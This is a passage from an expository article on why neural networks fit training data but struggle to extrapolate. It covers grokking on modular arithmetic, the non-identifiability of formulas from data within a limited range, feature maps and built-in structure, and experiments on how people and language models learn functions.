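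f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start. These slopes act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. That can be enough to fit the training data without being enough to generalise. If the features themselves change later, held-out accuracy rises.

Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a quadratic function of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn the function, while one that can change its features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, the first needs roughly 10,000 examples and the second roughly 100. With a number of examples between these two, a network can fit the data early and generalise only after its features change. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant keeps the features fixed for longer and lengthens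 the delay, while multiplying it by a small constant removes the delay. Large starting weights also keep the features fixed, which would explain what Liu and colleagues saw.

The three accounts are partly compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of them mathematically. In its account, the network first fits the data quickly using its initial features, then slowly moves towards a solution with smaller weights. The explanation based on changing features covers the widest range of cases, including those without weight decay, while circuit efficiency better explains which solution the network ends up with. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

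The evidence for rule learning is the held-out scores and the procedure in the weights, not the delay, whatever its cause. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same delay in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum of its inputs. The delay also occurs with handwritten digits, which have no compact formula. And networks that see most of an addition table learn it without any delay.

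### Hidden structure, fragile outcomes and tables without a pattern

A network may contain much of the procedure before the network can use it. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, with 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. These networks never grokked, and their held-out accuracy averaged 0.40%, below the 1% that guessing would give.

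In networks that do grok on this task, each useful unit has weights for a, b and the answer, and each of these three sets of weights follows a repeating wave as the numbers run from 0 to 96. The phase, or starting point, of the answer's wave equals the sum of the other two phases, which is how the unit adds angles. Swaroop found the same relation in the most regular units of the failed networks, then read off each unit's frequency and phases and built a new network from perfect waves with those values. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% accuracy. Swaroop also applied the method to random weights, which confirmed that the method alone did not produce this accuracy. Rebuilding also recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had just fitted their training data and had not yet grokked.

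The 95.8% is partly due to the rebuilding, because Swaroop knew that the weights should be waves and discarded everything else in them. But the phases came from training, so the failed networks had stored most of what the procedure requires. They did not use it to produce their answers, so they do not meet Freeborn's condition that a system must derive its predictions from its internal model.

Wrong labels don't always prevent grokking. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which a network first memorised its training data, including the errors. After it grokked, it could give the correct answers even for examples whose training labels were wrong, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

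Other results show that a single run can be misleading. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeatedly trained a tiny transformer with 11,856 weights, varying the random seed that determines details such as which examples it trains on. On the task (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, none of ten runs grokked when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, and all five did when trained on 40%. As Ootani increased the weight decay, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. Ootani also ran each of 300 seeds twice with different numbers of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. This changed whether the network grokked for 49 seeds but did not detectably change the overall rate.

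This fragility may be limited to very small networks with barely enough data. All five seeds that Nanda and colleagues plotted for their main experiment grokked. Ootani also counts a run as a success at 70% held-out accuracy, well below the 100% that the rule would give. The tiny network did not arrange its digits in a clean circle, so the angle-adding explanation may not apply to it. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) produced grokking in a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer, which lost almost no accuracy when they bypassed its middle layers.

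Networks can complete some tables but not others. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a finished Sudoku. The table for addition modulo 97 is one example. They made ten copies of it, randomly shuffling the rows, columns and symbols. In all 30 runs on these copies, the networks memorised the training cells and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000. In 24 runs on Latin squares built without a pattern like that of modular addition, the networks fitted the training cells but got less than 0.14% of the other cells right.

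Gu and colleagues also proved two results about large tables when the network sees a fixed share of the cells. For addition, every solution with the smallest possible weights gets nearly all the held-out cells right once the table is large enough, which fits the idea that pressure towards small weights leads to the rule. For a Latin square chosen at random, no method that uses only the visible cells can reliably reach any fixed accuracy on the held-out cells, so the failures on patternless tables don't show a weakness specific to networks.

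Networks can also complete shuffled tables whose formulas are very long. One such table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial. A short formula, however, may not be easy for a network to find. In the experiments by Power and colleagues, no network generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which has only three terms, within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### From a finished table to new numbers

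A network that learns a shuffled table just as well as the original isn't using the fact that the symbols stand for numbers, which complicates the claim that these networks learn addition. Power and colleagues point out that adding modulo 96 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 give the same table under different names. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so multiplying non-zero numbers means adding exponents modulo 4, and 2 × 4 = 2¹ × 2² = 2³ = 3. A network that completes the table has learned the pattern that the two operations share, and nothing in its training distinguishes one operation from the other.

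All the held-out cells also use symbols that the network saw in other cells. Suppose that the number 50 never appeared in training for addition modulo 113. Each number has its own input, so the network has to learn each number's angle separately. No example would correct the weights for 50, just as none corrected those for the last digit in Marcus's copying experiment. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay would multiply the weights for 50 by 0.999 at every training step. After 10,000 steps, they would be less than a twenty-thousandth of their original size, and 50 would have no usable angle. If someone then put 50 at the right point on the circle, the rest of the calculation should work, because the procedure for adding angles is general.

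These networks also avoid the straight-line continuation that makes ReLU networks fail on x², because they receive each number as a separate symbol. Training can put each of the 113 numbers in any position, but the network has no position for a 114th. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what today's networks do. A later section considers whether language models, which see numbers in many contexts, use angles for ordinary addition.

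A direct test would train networks until they grok and then give them numbers from outside the table. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists an AI system's proposal for such a test, with larger numbers and longer permutations, but gives no results for it.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) ran a closely related test by withholding an entry of the rule itself. The task was to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. In the main experiment, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each possible pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by excluding from the loss every prediction that depended directly on it.

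Predicting from the most similar training examples gives the wrong answer here. If the hidden pattern is 111, the correct output is 1. The most similar patterns are 011, 101 and 110, and all of them give 0, because changing any one cell makes the number of 1s even. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour prediction, kernel regression with the usual similarity measures and several other methods must get the hidden entry wrong.

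The entry still affected training indirectly. The network predicted four steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the hidden pattern therefore caused errors one step later in cells that did count towards the loss. Gray showed that two steps are enough to determine the missing output uniquely, but one step isn't.

A two-layer transformer often found the missing entry, but not reliably. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. When Gray trained for 220 passes on the patterns the network had failed on at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A rule over five cells has 32 entries, which leaves more of them visible. On one such rule, all ten runs succeeded with eight entries hidden. When the network predicted only a single step of that rule, all ten runs failed, and their accuracy was about what the network would get by always giving the most common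 output among the hidden entries.

This rules out the claim that transformers can only predict from similarity to their training examples. It is weaker evidence about rules that a network has "never seen", because training penalised the network for the consequences of a wrong entry. The hidden pattern also used familiar values in familiar positions, so it is closer to an empty cell in an addition table than to a new number. Marcus's network got no comparable feedback, because nothing in its training depended on how it would handle a last digit of 1.

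## The view that data alone cannot settle the formula

Marcus's copying network went wrong on odd numbers because its training examples fitted two rules equally well. Aguilar and colleagues argue that this happens whenever examples come from a limited range. Infinitely many processes give nearly the same outputs inside that range and very different outputs outside it. The examples can't determine which of these a network follows outside the range, so something else has to, such as the network's design, the form of its input, or its earlier training on other data. A ReLU network, for example, continues in a straight line because of its design.

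Their main example compares the sine wave with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which consists of the first five terms of an infinite sum that equals sin x:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

Aguilar and colleagues call two processes observationally equivalent on a window, to within ε, if the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs is at most ε. For the sine and the polynomial, that difference is only 0.0016 between −π and π. Outside that window they can differ far more. The sine is 0 at both x = π and x = 3π, but the polynomial is about 0.007 at π and about 796 at 3π.

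### Telling two processes apart

Suppose a researcher knows that the data came from one of two processes and wants to find out which. There are n examples from the window, and each output includes random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two processes, any test gives the right answer with probability at most

Φ(√n·ε/2σ),

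where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The proof treats the n outputs as one point in n-dimensional space. Without noise, one process would put the point at A and the other at B, typically no more than about √n·ε apart. Noise shifts the point, and the best possible test picks whichever of A and B is nearer to where it is observed. The test fails only when noise moves the point more than halfway from one to the other. Noise along the line between A and B has standard deviation σ, so the test succeeds with probability Φ(distance/2σ). The distance between A and B depends on which inputs are in the sample, but averaging over samples can't raise the probability above the bound, because equal increases in the squared distance raise the probability by less each time.

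With 100 examples, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, A and B are 0.1 apart. Half of that is half a standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so no test can guarantee more than about 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Guaranteeing 95% would take at least about 1,080 examples, or about 108,000 if the gap were 0.001. The bound applies to every method that uses only examples from the window, including comparing training losses or running cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the examples for testing.

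Without noise, the bound no longer restricts anything, and a single exact measurement at x = π would distinguish the sine from the polynomial. But this works only if those two are already the only candidates. If the process could be any function, even perfect data don't determine its values outside the range they cover, as the four-unit network described earlier illustrates.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with sines, powers and exponentials have too little noise for the bound to matter. An ideal test could have identified the right process in all of them. The failures are therefore evidence about how networks and common selection methods use data, and they don't follow from the theorem.

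A few examples from just past the boundary can be more informative than many inside it, because the processes start to differ there. If the gap between them grows by r for each unit past the boundary, its root-mean-square size over a strip of width w is r·w/√3. If r and w are both 0.5 and the noise is still 0.1, the best test would choose correctly about 99% of the time from ten examples spread evenly over the strip.

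Aguilar and colleagues tried this on a slightly noisy sine wave, with 200 training points between −π and 0. They compared four candidates: a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree 7 and degree 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. Choosing by the error on 100 points between 0 and π correctly selected the sine and cosine in all 300 trials.

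That strip was as wide as the training window, so the comparison rather favors the method. With 100 points in a narrower strip, the method was right 90% of the time when the strip was 5% of the window's width and 99% when it was 20%. Below 3%, it did worse than cross-validation. The method also can't distinguish between candidates that agree throughout the strip and diverge further out. It requires data from outside the window, although a researcher can imitate this by training on the middle of the available range and testing on the edges.

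### Same data, different continuations

In the main experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 256 tanh units on 128 noise-free points of sin x between −π and π. Between π and 3π, its average error was 155.9% of the average size of the true values, while always answering 0 would have given 100%. They then trained an identical network that received the pair (sin x, cos x) in place of x, and its error outside the training range was 0.3%. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range.

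A fixed transformation of the input, like this one, is called a feature map. This one maps every number to a point on a circle, with x and x + 2π at the same point. The training inputs cover the whole circle, so every later input falls among the training points. In effect, the feature map turns extrapolation into interpolation. The network also has very little to learn, because one of its two inputs is already the correct output.

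The same sine and cosine inputs would be a mistake if the polynomial were the true process. The network that used them made predictions that were off by 99.8% when measured against the polynomial. Given only x, SINDy built its formulas from powers of x. It failed to continue the sine, but it continued data from the polynomial with an error of 0.0%.

Aguilar and colleagues also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN (2025) predicts missing values in tables, and TimesFM 1.0 (2024) continues series of numbers. Outside the window, TabPFN had an error of 226.2% on the sine when given x alone and 0.1% with sin x and cos x as columns. TimesFM had an error of 8.9% on the plain series and 1.0% with the sine and cosine added.

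The 8.9% suggests that training on other series had already given TimesFM a tendency to continue waves. TimesFM continued the series as a wave even when it came from the polynomial. Its predictions were then within 9.5% of the sine but missed the polynomial by 99.8%.

A second experiment compared x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by about 7.5% between those points. At x = 10, the square is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. Taking logarithms turns each of them into a straight line, but in different coordinates:

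log(x²) = 2·log x

log(4^(x−1)) = (x − 1)·log 4.

A straight-line fit of log y against log x assumes a power of x, and a straight-line fit of log y against x assumes an exponential. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 150 noisy points between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. The table gives the errors outside the training range when the data came from x². In this experiment, they restricted SINDy to straight lines.

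| Input and output | SINDy | Network | TabPFN | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 61.8% | 85.1% | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| log x and log y | 3.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 28.3% |
| x and log y | over 9,999% | 78.5% | 85.2% | over 9,999% |

The matching logarithms solved the problem for the straight-line fit but barely helped the network. Unlike the circle, a logarithm does not bring new inputs back into the training range. The training values of log x run from 0 to 0.69 and the test values from 0.69 to 2.30, so the network still has to extrapolate, and its tanh units level off outside the training range. TabPFN likewise stays within the range of the training outputs. A ReLU network might have done better, since it extrapolates in a straight line and the target here is a straight line.

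With the straight-line fit, comparing errors inside the window would also have identified the right process. The error there was about 1% with the matching logarithms and 3% with the others. The network's errors were 1.4% and 1.2%, which slightly favours the wrong process. A flexible network can fit the window well in either form, so a good fit there is little evidence that the form is right.

Restricting the model to straight lines isn't always best, however. Aguilar and colleagues also used the target sin x·cos 2x, with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs. Since

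sin x·cos 2x = ½(sin 3x − sin x),

a weighted sum of those inputs can't produce the target, because none of them is sin 3x. The weighted sum had an error of about 82% outside the window, compared with 2.5% for a network, which can combine its inputs in nonlinear ways. The feature map and the type of model have to suit each other as well as the process.

### Building the assumption into the network

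A designer can also change the network's units instead of transforming its input. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, designed a network whose units compute the operations common in physics formulas. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, as usual. Some units then pass their sum on unchanged, others take its sine, cosine or sigmoid, and others multiply two sums. If training removes most of the connections, a reader can write what remains as a formula.

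Martius and Lampert remove unneeded connections during training by penalizing the total size of the weights. The penalty is off for the first quarter of training, so that the weights can reach reasonable values, and then it pushes most of them to zero. For the last twentieth, the penalty is off again and the near-zero weights are fixed at zero, so that the remaining weights can fit the data without being shrunk. They train many such networks and rank them by error on held-out examples and by how few units they use. They choose the network with the best combined rank, because they assume the simplest formula that fits is probably the right one.

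They tested this on a pendulum, where the network had to predict −sin θ and ω/9.81 from the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. In training, both inputs were between −2 and 2. On test points out to 4, its error was 0.016, not much more than the noise of 0.01, while an ordinary tanh network had an error of 0.364. The new network found sin(−θ) and 0.103·ω, which are the right formulas apart from a small error in the constant.

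Having the right units isn't always enough. One test formula was

y = ((1 + x₂)·sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄)/3.

The network could represent the correct formula, but in nine runs out of ten it learned an approximation that used a cosine. Its average error far from the training range was 0.35, barely better than the ordinary network's 0.40. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, the network found the correct formula every time and the error fell to 0.011. But someone who didn't already know the formula would have had no reason to remove them.

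A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong formula. When the target contained x₂ multiplied by a cosine, the selected network used five units to closely approximate the target for x₂ between −2 and 2, but the true formula needs at least six. The network also had little advantage over an ordinary one when it could not express the true formula. The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart require division, which the network lacked. Far outside the training range, its error was 0.180, against 0.195 for the ordinary network. Just outside the range, it did worse, with an error of 0.062 against 0.018.

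A more limited change is to give an otherwise ordinary network units whose output repeats. Aguilar and colleagues cite Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, who in 2020 designed an activation function with a built-in periodic tendency because standard networks fail on periodic functions. A weighted sum of waves keeps oscillating at any distance from the training range, whereas a sum of tanh units levels off. Xu and colleagues found that networks with cosine units extrapolated cosine targets well, but they tested only targets with one or two inputs because cosine units are hard to train on more.

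For problems that take many steps, the design can match the algorithm. A standard way to find shortest paths, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates the shortest known distance d to each point u:

new d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the link from v to u].

If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 5 from the start, and their links to u have lengths 4 and 1, the update gives min(3 + 4, 5 + 1) = 6. Similarly, a graph neural network applies the same small network to each neighbour and link, combines the results, and repeats. Most such networks combine the results by adding them. If the design takes the minimum instead, the small network only has to learn d(v) plus the length of the link, which is a linear function that a ReLU network can extrapolate. With addition, the small network would have to reproduce the effect of the minimum, which isn't linear.

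Xu and colleagues call this match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if it can carry out the algorithm with a few modules that are each easy to learn. The repetition over points and rounds is already in the design, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The modules can compute any easily learned function when inputs are like those in training, but for extrapolation Xu and colleagues propose the stricter condition that the functions the modules have to learn are linear.

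They proved this for a simple task, finding the largest number of links at any point in a graph. Under the same idealised assumptions as their earlier theorems, a network that takes a maximum at the end learns the rule exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on rings, where every point has two links, doesn't meet this condition. A network that only adds can't extrapolate on this task.

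In experiments on shortest paths, networks that took the minimum did better than those that added when tested on graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths. The networks that took the minimum still made larger errors when all the training graphs had very few links or very many, so even a network with the right design needs suitable data.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, make a much less specific change, replacing a single network with a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. They reason from the differential equations that functions satisfy. For example, sin x satisfies y″ = −y, and they argue that oscillation requires an equation of at least second order, meaning one that involves a second derivative. Subnetworks of different depths satisfy equations of different orders, so their sum should be able to imitate more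 kinds of behaviour.

| Target | Standard network | Sum of subnetworks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The table shows the average squared error outside the training range. The change reduced the error most on the sine. It made the error on tanh about four times as large, probably because it weakened the standard network's tendency to level off. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasts but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

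Dakhmouche and Gorji also prove that any network of sigmoid or tanh units approaches a constant far from its data. This includes their own network, which can therefore follow a sine for only a limited distance. The improvement is real but doesn't show that the network learned the rule.

### Whether people supply the answer

Rocha and colleagues object that all known repairs work because a person has built in the right structure. They see this as a limit on what larger networks alone can achieve, because someone has to provide the structure if the network doesn't work it out from data.

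In the sine experiment, a weighted sum of sin x and cos x can only be a wave of the form A·sin(x + c). The person who chose the feature map therefore settled the shape and frequency in advance, and left the data to supply A and c. Xu and colleagues supplied almost as much of the formula when they trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. Their networks did poorly on new masses and distances until the researchers gave them, for each pair of objects, the mass of one times the displacement between the two, divided by the cube of their distance. This quantity adds no information about the objects, but it is Newton's law of gravity up to a constant.

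However, every learner needs some assumption. Aguilar and colleagues cite Wolpert's 1996 result that if all possible labellings of the inputs are equally likely, every learning method has the same expected error on inputs it hasn't seen. Rocha and colleagues accept the general point, but say that systems that work with explicit formulas depend on people just as much, and that the difference is whether the dependence is visible. People have prior assumptions too, which the next section covers. Relying on an assumption therefore can't count against a network, and it is more useful to ask how much of the formula the assumption supplied.

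Very general assumptions commit us to little, but they may not be enough to choose between formulas. Assuming smoothness doesn't help to choose between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, because both are smooth. Preferring simple functions sometimes helps. Dakhmouche and Gorji state that extrapolation has no definite answer without such a preference, and they measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to write a function's differential equation. The sine seems simpler by this measure, because its equation, y″ = −y, is of second order, whereas the most obvious equation for the polynomial sets its tenth derivative to zero. But the equations for the other pair, (y′)² = 4y for x² and y′ = (log 4)·y for the exponential, where log is the natural logarithm, are about equally short, so this measure would hardly help to choose between them.

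Between these extremes, some fairly weak assumptions have been enough. Martius and Lampert gave their network a short list of common operations, and training determined which ones the pendulum needed and how to combine them. Building a minimum into a graph network also leaves part of the update to be learned. A later section discusses the effect of restricting a transformer to recent positions in planetary orbits.

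Aguilar and colleagues found that a weak assumption worked as well as a specific one in a test on medical images. They trained an image network to detect tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on samples from a fourth, where the dyes gave the images different colours. They scored it by how often it ranked a tumour image above a normal one. The score on the fourth hospital's images was 0.754 without any correction and 0.984 after a correction based on how dyes absorb light. Rescaling the colours of each image to a standard average and spread, which uses no information about dyes, gave 0.987. This task has no compact formula, so the result shows only that an assumption can help with new inputs without describing the underlying process in detail.

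Another experiment shows how a weak assumption can fail. Aguilar and colleagues trained a transformer to label each position in a sequence whose correct labels repeated with a fixed period. When they gave it the position as a sine and cosine with the right period, it made almost no errors beyond the training length. When they supplied waves but left training to find the frequencies, the results were much less reliable. With a period of 64 and four adjustable waves, the transformer labelled every position within the training length correctly, but its average error beyond that length was 66.7%. The spread across its three runs matches one perfect run and two complete failures. The network could represent the rule, but training found it only sometimes.

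A nearly correct assumption can still lead to large errors outside the training range. On a periodic function of two inputs, the error there was 0.008 with sine and cosine features at the exact frequency, 0.258 with features at a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 with no such features. Inside the training range, the wrong frequency fitted slightly better than the right one. On a function that multiplied the sines of four inputs, supplying the features for only one, two or three of the inputs was worse than supplying none.

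An assumption can also come from other data, as TimesFM's tendency to continue waves presumably did. This partly answers Rocha and colleagues, since whoever collected TimesFM's training series did not have to know the formula in the sine experiment. But the examples in the window did not determine the formula, because TimesFM continued the polynomial as a wave too.

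## How well people spot formulas

Marcus's argument against the copying network depends on a comparison with people, who can easily copy numbers they have never seen. That ability doesn't show that they would also recognise x² from a few points and continue it correctly. Psychologists have tested similar abilities since the 1960s in function-learning experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly sees an input, predicts the output and sees the right answer. The experimenter then tests new inputs, some inside the training range and some outside it, without giving answers.

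### Extrapolating with bars on a screen

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 students how the amount of an invented substance affects arousal. A bar showed the amount, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students answered by setting the length of a second bar, from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the right answer. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. One group learned the straight line y = 2.2x + 30, another learned an exponential curve that levels off as it rises, and the third learned the quadratic y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks at x = 50. The test used 45 new amounts, with 15 below the training range, 15 inside it and 15 above it.

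By the end of training, the students' answers were off by 2.4 units on average. On new amounts inside the training range, they were off by 3.2. Outside it, the errors were larger, and the average answers were too low for the line and too high for both curves, at both ends.

On the quadratic, 29 of the 36 students continued the curve downwards on both sides, and some followed it closely. But on average, these 29 students' answers fell only to 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end, where the formula gives about 10. A straight line continuing the curve's slope from the edge of the training range would reach about 80. Of the other seven, five extrapolated only at the low end, and two repeated answers they had learned in training. As with networks, these differences did not show up in scores inside the training range.

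More varied examples made no reliable difference either to students' answers inside the range or to those outside it. Some students saw only 8 different amounts, many times each, while others saw 20 or 50. DeLosh and colleagues also got nearly the same results when they repeated the quadratic experiment with 24 students whom they told only to learn each pair, without mentioning any relationship between the pairs.

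The errors on the straight line are the most surprising, because a student who had learned 2.2x + 30 would have been as accurate at 90 as at 60. Part of the error at the high end could come from the response scale. It stopped at 250, just above the line's highest value, so answers there had more room to be too low than too high. The scale's limit doesn't explain why answers were also too low at the low end.

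### Associations, rules and a hybrid

Psychologists have two main kinds of model for this task. In associative models, people store the pairs they have seen and answer a new input based on how similar it is to the old ones. The simplest version returns the nearest stored answer, so it never gives an output that wasn't in the training data. In rule-based models, people estimate the numbers in a formula, such as a polynomial, and apply it to every input. A learner with the right kind of formula should do as well outside the training range as inside it.

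DeLosh and colleagues fitted models of both kinds to the last 50 training trials and compared their predictions with the students' answers on the new amounts. The polynomial model continued the line and the quadratic perfectly, which the students did not. A rule-based model that used logarithms made errors, but some were in the wrong direction. The associative model gave outputs slightly beyond those in training, but no setting made it extrapolate nearly as far as the students did.

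They therefore proposed a hybrid called EXAM, which learns by association but answers with a straight-line rule. For a new input x, it finds the closest training input xᵢ, recalls the output yᵢ, and adjusts it using the slope between the neighbouring examples:

prediction = yᵢ + (x − xᵢ)·(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

At the edge of the training range, where xᵢ has only one neighbour, EXAM uses xᵢ itself in place of the missing one. Suppose a student has perfectly learned the quadratic's outputs for eight inputs, the lowest of which are 30.5 and 36. The outputs for those two are 178.3 and 193.7, so the slope between them is about 2.8. For an input of 10, repeating the output learned for the nearest input gives 178, EXAM gives about 121, and the quadratic gives 77.

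EXAM matched the students best of the four models, although it did less well at the low end of the straight line. Its rule is close to joining points with straight lines, so the average student extrapolated rather like a ReLU network. Some students, though, followed the quadratic closely. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, also cite evidence that people can extrapolate along curves, which EXAM can't explain. In other experiments they review, people given data that a single curve could explain answered as if there were several overlapping straight lines.

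### What people expect before they see the data

Functions have a fairly consistent order of difficulty for people. According to Lucas and colleagues, people usually learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and lines more easily than curves. Curves that change direction are harder still, and cycles are especially hard. In one experiment, the average human error was 0.18 on a line, 0.28 on a quadratic and 0.68 on a cyclic function. People also interpolate better than they extrapolate, and their extrapolations tend towards rising lines that pass through zero. This tendency could explain why the students DeLosh and colleagues tested gave answers that were too low at the low end of a line that starts at 30.

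Lucas and colleagues describe another experiment that shows this preference more directly. Each participant's answers became the training data for the next participant in a chain. The first participant saw a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants' answers tended towards the line y = x. The original data had less influence with each step, so the answers increasingly reflected what the participants expected.

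Lucas and colleagues express these expectations as probabilities. Before fitting any data, their fullest model gives rising lines a weight of 8, falling lines 1, quadratics 0.1 and other smooth curves 0.01. It therefore favours a rising line over a quadratic unless the quadratic makes the data more than 80 times as probable as the line does. They chose these kinds of function because of earlier results on what people find easy, so the model describes people's preferences but doesn't explain where they come from.

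They also show that rules and similarity are less opposed than they seem. Suppose that the rule is y = b₀ + b₁x, and that before seeing any data the learner treats b₀ and b₁ as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′, which measures how strongly they vary together, is then

1 + x·x′.

A learner who uses this expression to measure similarity makes exactly the same predictions as one who estimates the line. The learner can extrapolate because the training examples still influence predictions for inputs far from them. With more common measures, similarity falls to zero as inputs get further apart, so the examples have no influence on those predictions.

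Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, propose that people's expectations fit the problems they meet in everyday life. They had a large language model (they give Claude 2 as an example) write about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The linear relationships mostly had positive slopes and offsets close to zero.

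They then trained a transformer to solve these problems from examples in its input, without changing its weights for each new problem. The functions that are hard for people were also hard for the transformer. Its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. They also compared its predictions with curves that people had drawn to show what they thought lay behind scatter plots. Outside the range of the points, its average squared difference from the drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar model trained on expectations that researchers had designed by hand.

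This is good evidence that such expectations are enough to produce much of the human pattern, but weaker evidence that people get them from their surroundings. The 75% figure is for problems written by a language model, which learned from human text and may have picked up people's preference for straight-line examples. Jagadish and colleagues compared the problems with real data sets, which reduces this concern, but people also choose which data to collect, so those data sets could reflect the same preference.

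### Language models on similar tasks

Language models can do a version of the function-learning task when the examples are in the prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Each model was given up to 49 pairs of numbers and asked for the output at a new input. The pairs came from functions drawn at random from families with known smoothness. With more examples, the models' errors approached those of a statistical method that was given the family in advance.

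The models also did much better than copying the nearest example's output would be expected to do, but that baseline is easy to beat. The noise had the same variance as the functions' own values, so always answering 0, the average, would do at least as well as copying. The new inputs came from the same range as the examples, and the random functions had no compact formula to find. The experiment therefore tests local approximation and doesn't show whether these models can find a rule.

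Akata and colleagues report that the language models' predictions seemed to reflect rougher functions than people expect, at least with a single input. However, they did not test people, and their measure is biased towards rough functions because these allow a wider spread of answers. A statistical model that assumed smooth functions also appeared to favour rough ones. After a correction, the language models' predictions fitted smoother functions better in some cases, but still suggested functions that vary over short distances. They also cite a 2023 finding that GPT-3 is biased towards increasing functions, which is closer to the human preference.

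*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares how well GPT-4 and people learn rules about objects. The learner sees objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and must work out which ones an invented word such as "wudsy" describes. Propositional rules combine features with "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". First-order rules can also depend on the other objects shown, as in "the only blue object". In the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly on the propositional rules, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. On the first-order rules, GPT-4 got 73.7% and people got 79.2%.

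A learner could get a high score on the propositional rules by memorising. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make only 27 different objects, and each list contained about 75. If all 27 were equally likely, roughly nine in ten objects in the last quarter of a list would already have appeared with their correct labels.

Asking for the rule itself is a better test. GPT-4's final answer was equivalent to the true rule for 44.1% of the propositional rules and none of the first-order rules. A Bayesian model, which starts with a set of logical operators and looks for the most probable combination given the examples, got 82.4% of the propositional rules and 22.7% of the first-order rules. In one case the true rule was "blue or small", but GPT-4's rule covered only small triangles and rectangles and accounted for 70% of the known labels. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated propositional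 rules 96.3% of the time, so those rules reflected how it classified the objects.

Nobody knows what percentage people would score. The original experimenters asked participants to describe their rules but did not analyse the descriptions, which were much vaguer than the participants' choices. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, like GPT-4, might string features together to cover the examples instead of finding the short rule. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

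### Recognising a formula in written numbers

The students in the bar experiment had to estimate lengths. Finding a formula in a table of written numbers is a different task, because people can do exact arithmetic on the numbers and use what they learned at school. Suppose that the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 8, 11, 16, 23 and 32. The outputs increase by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these increases themselves rise by 2 each time. Square numbers have the same increases, since

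(n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1.

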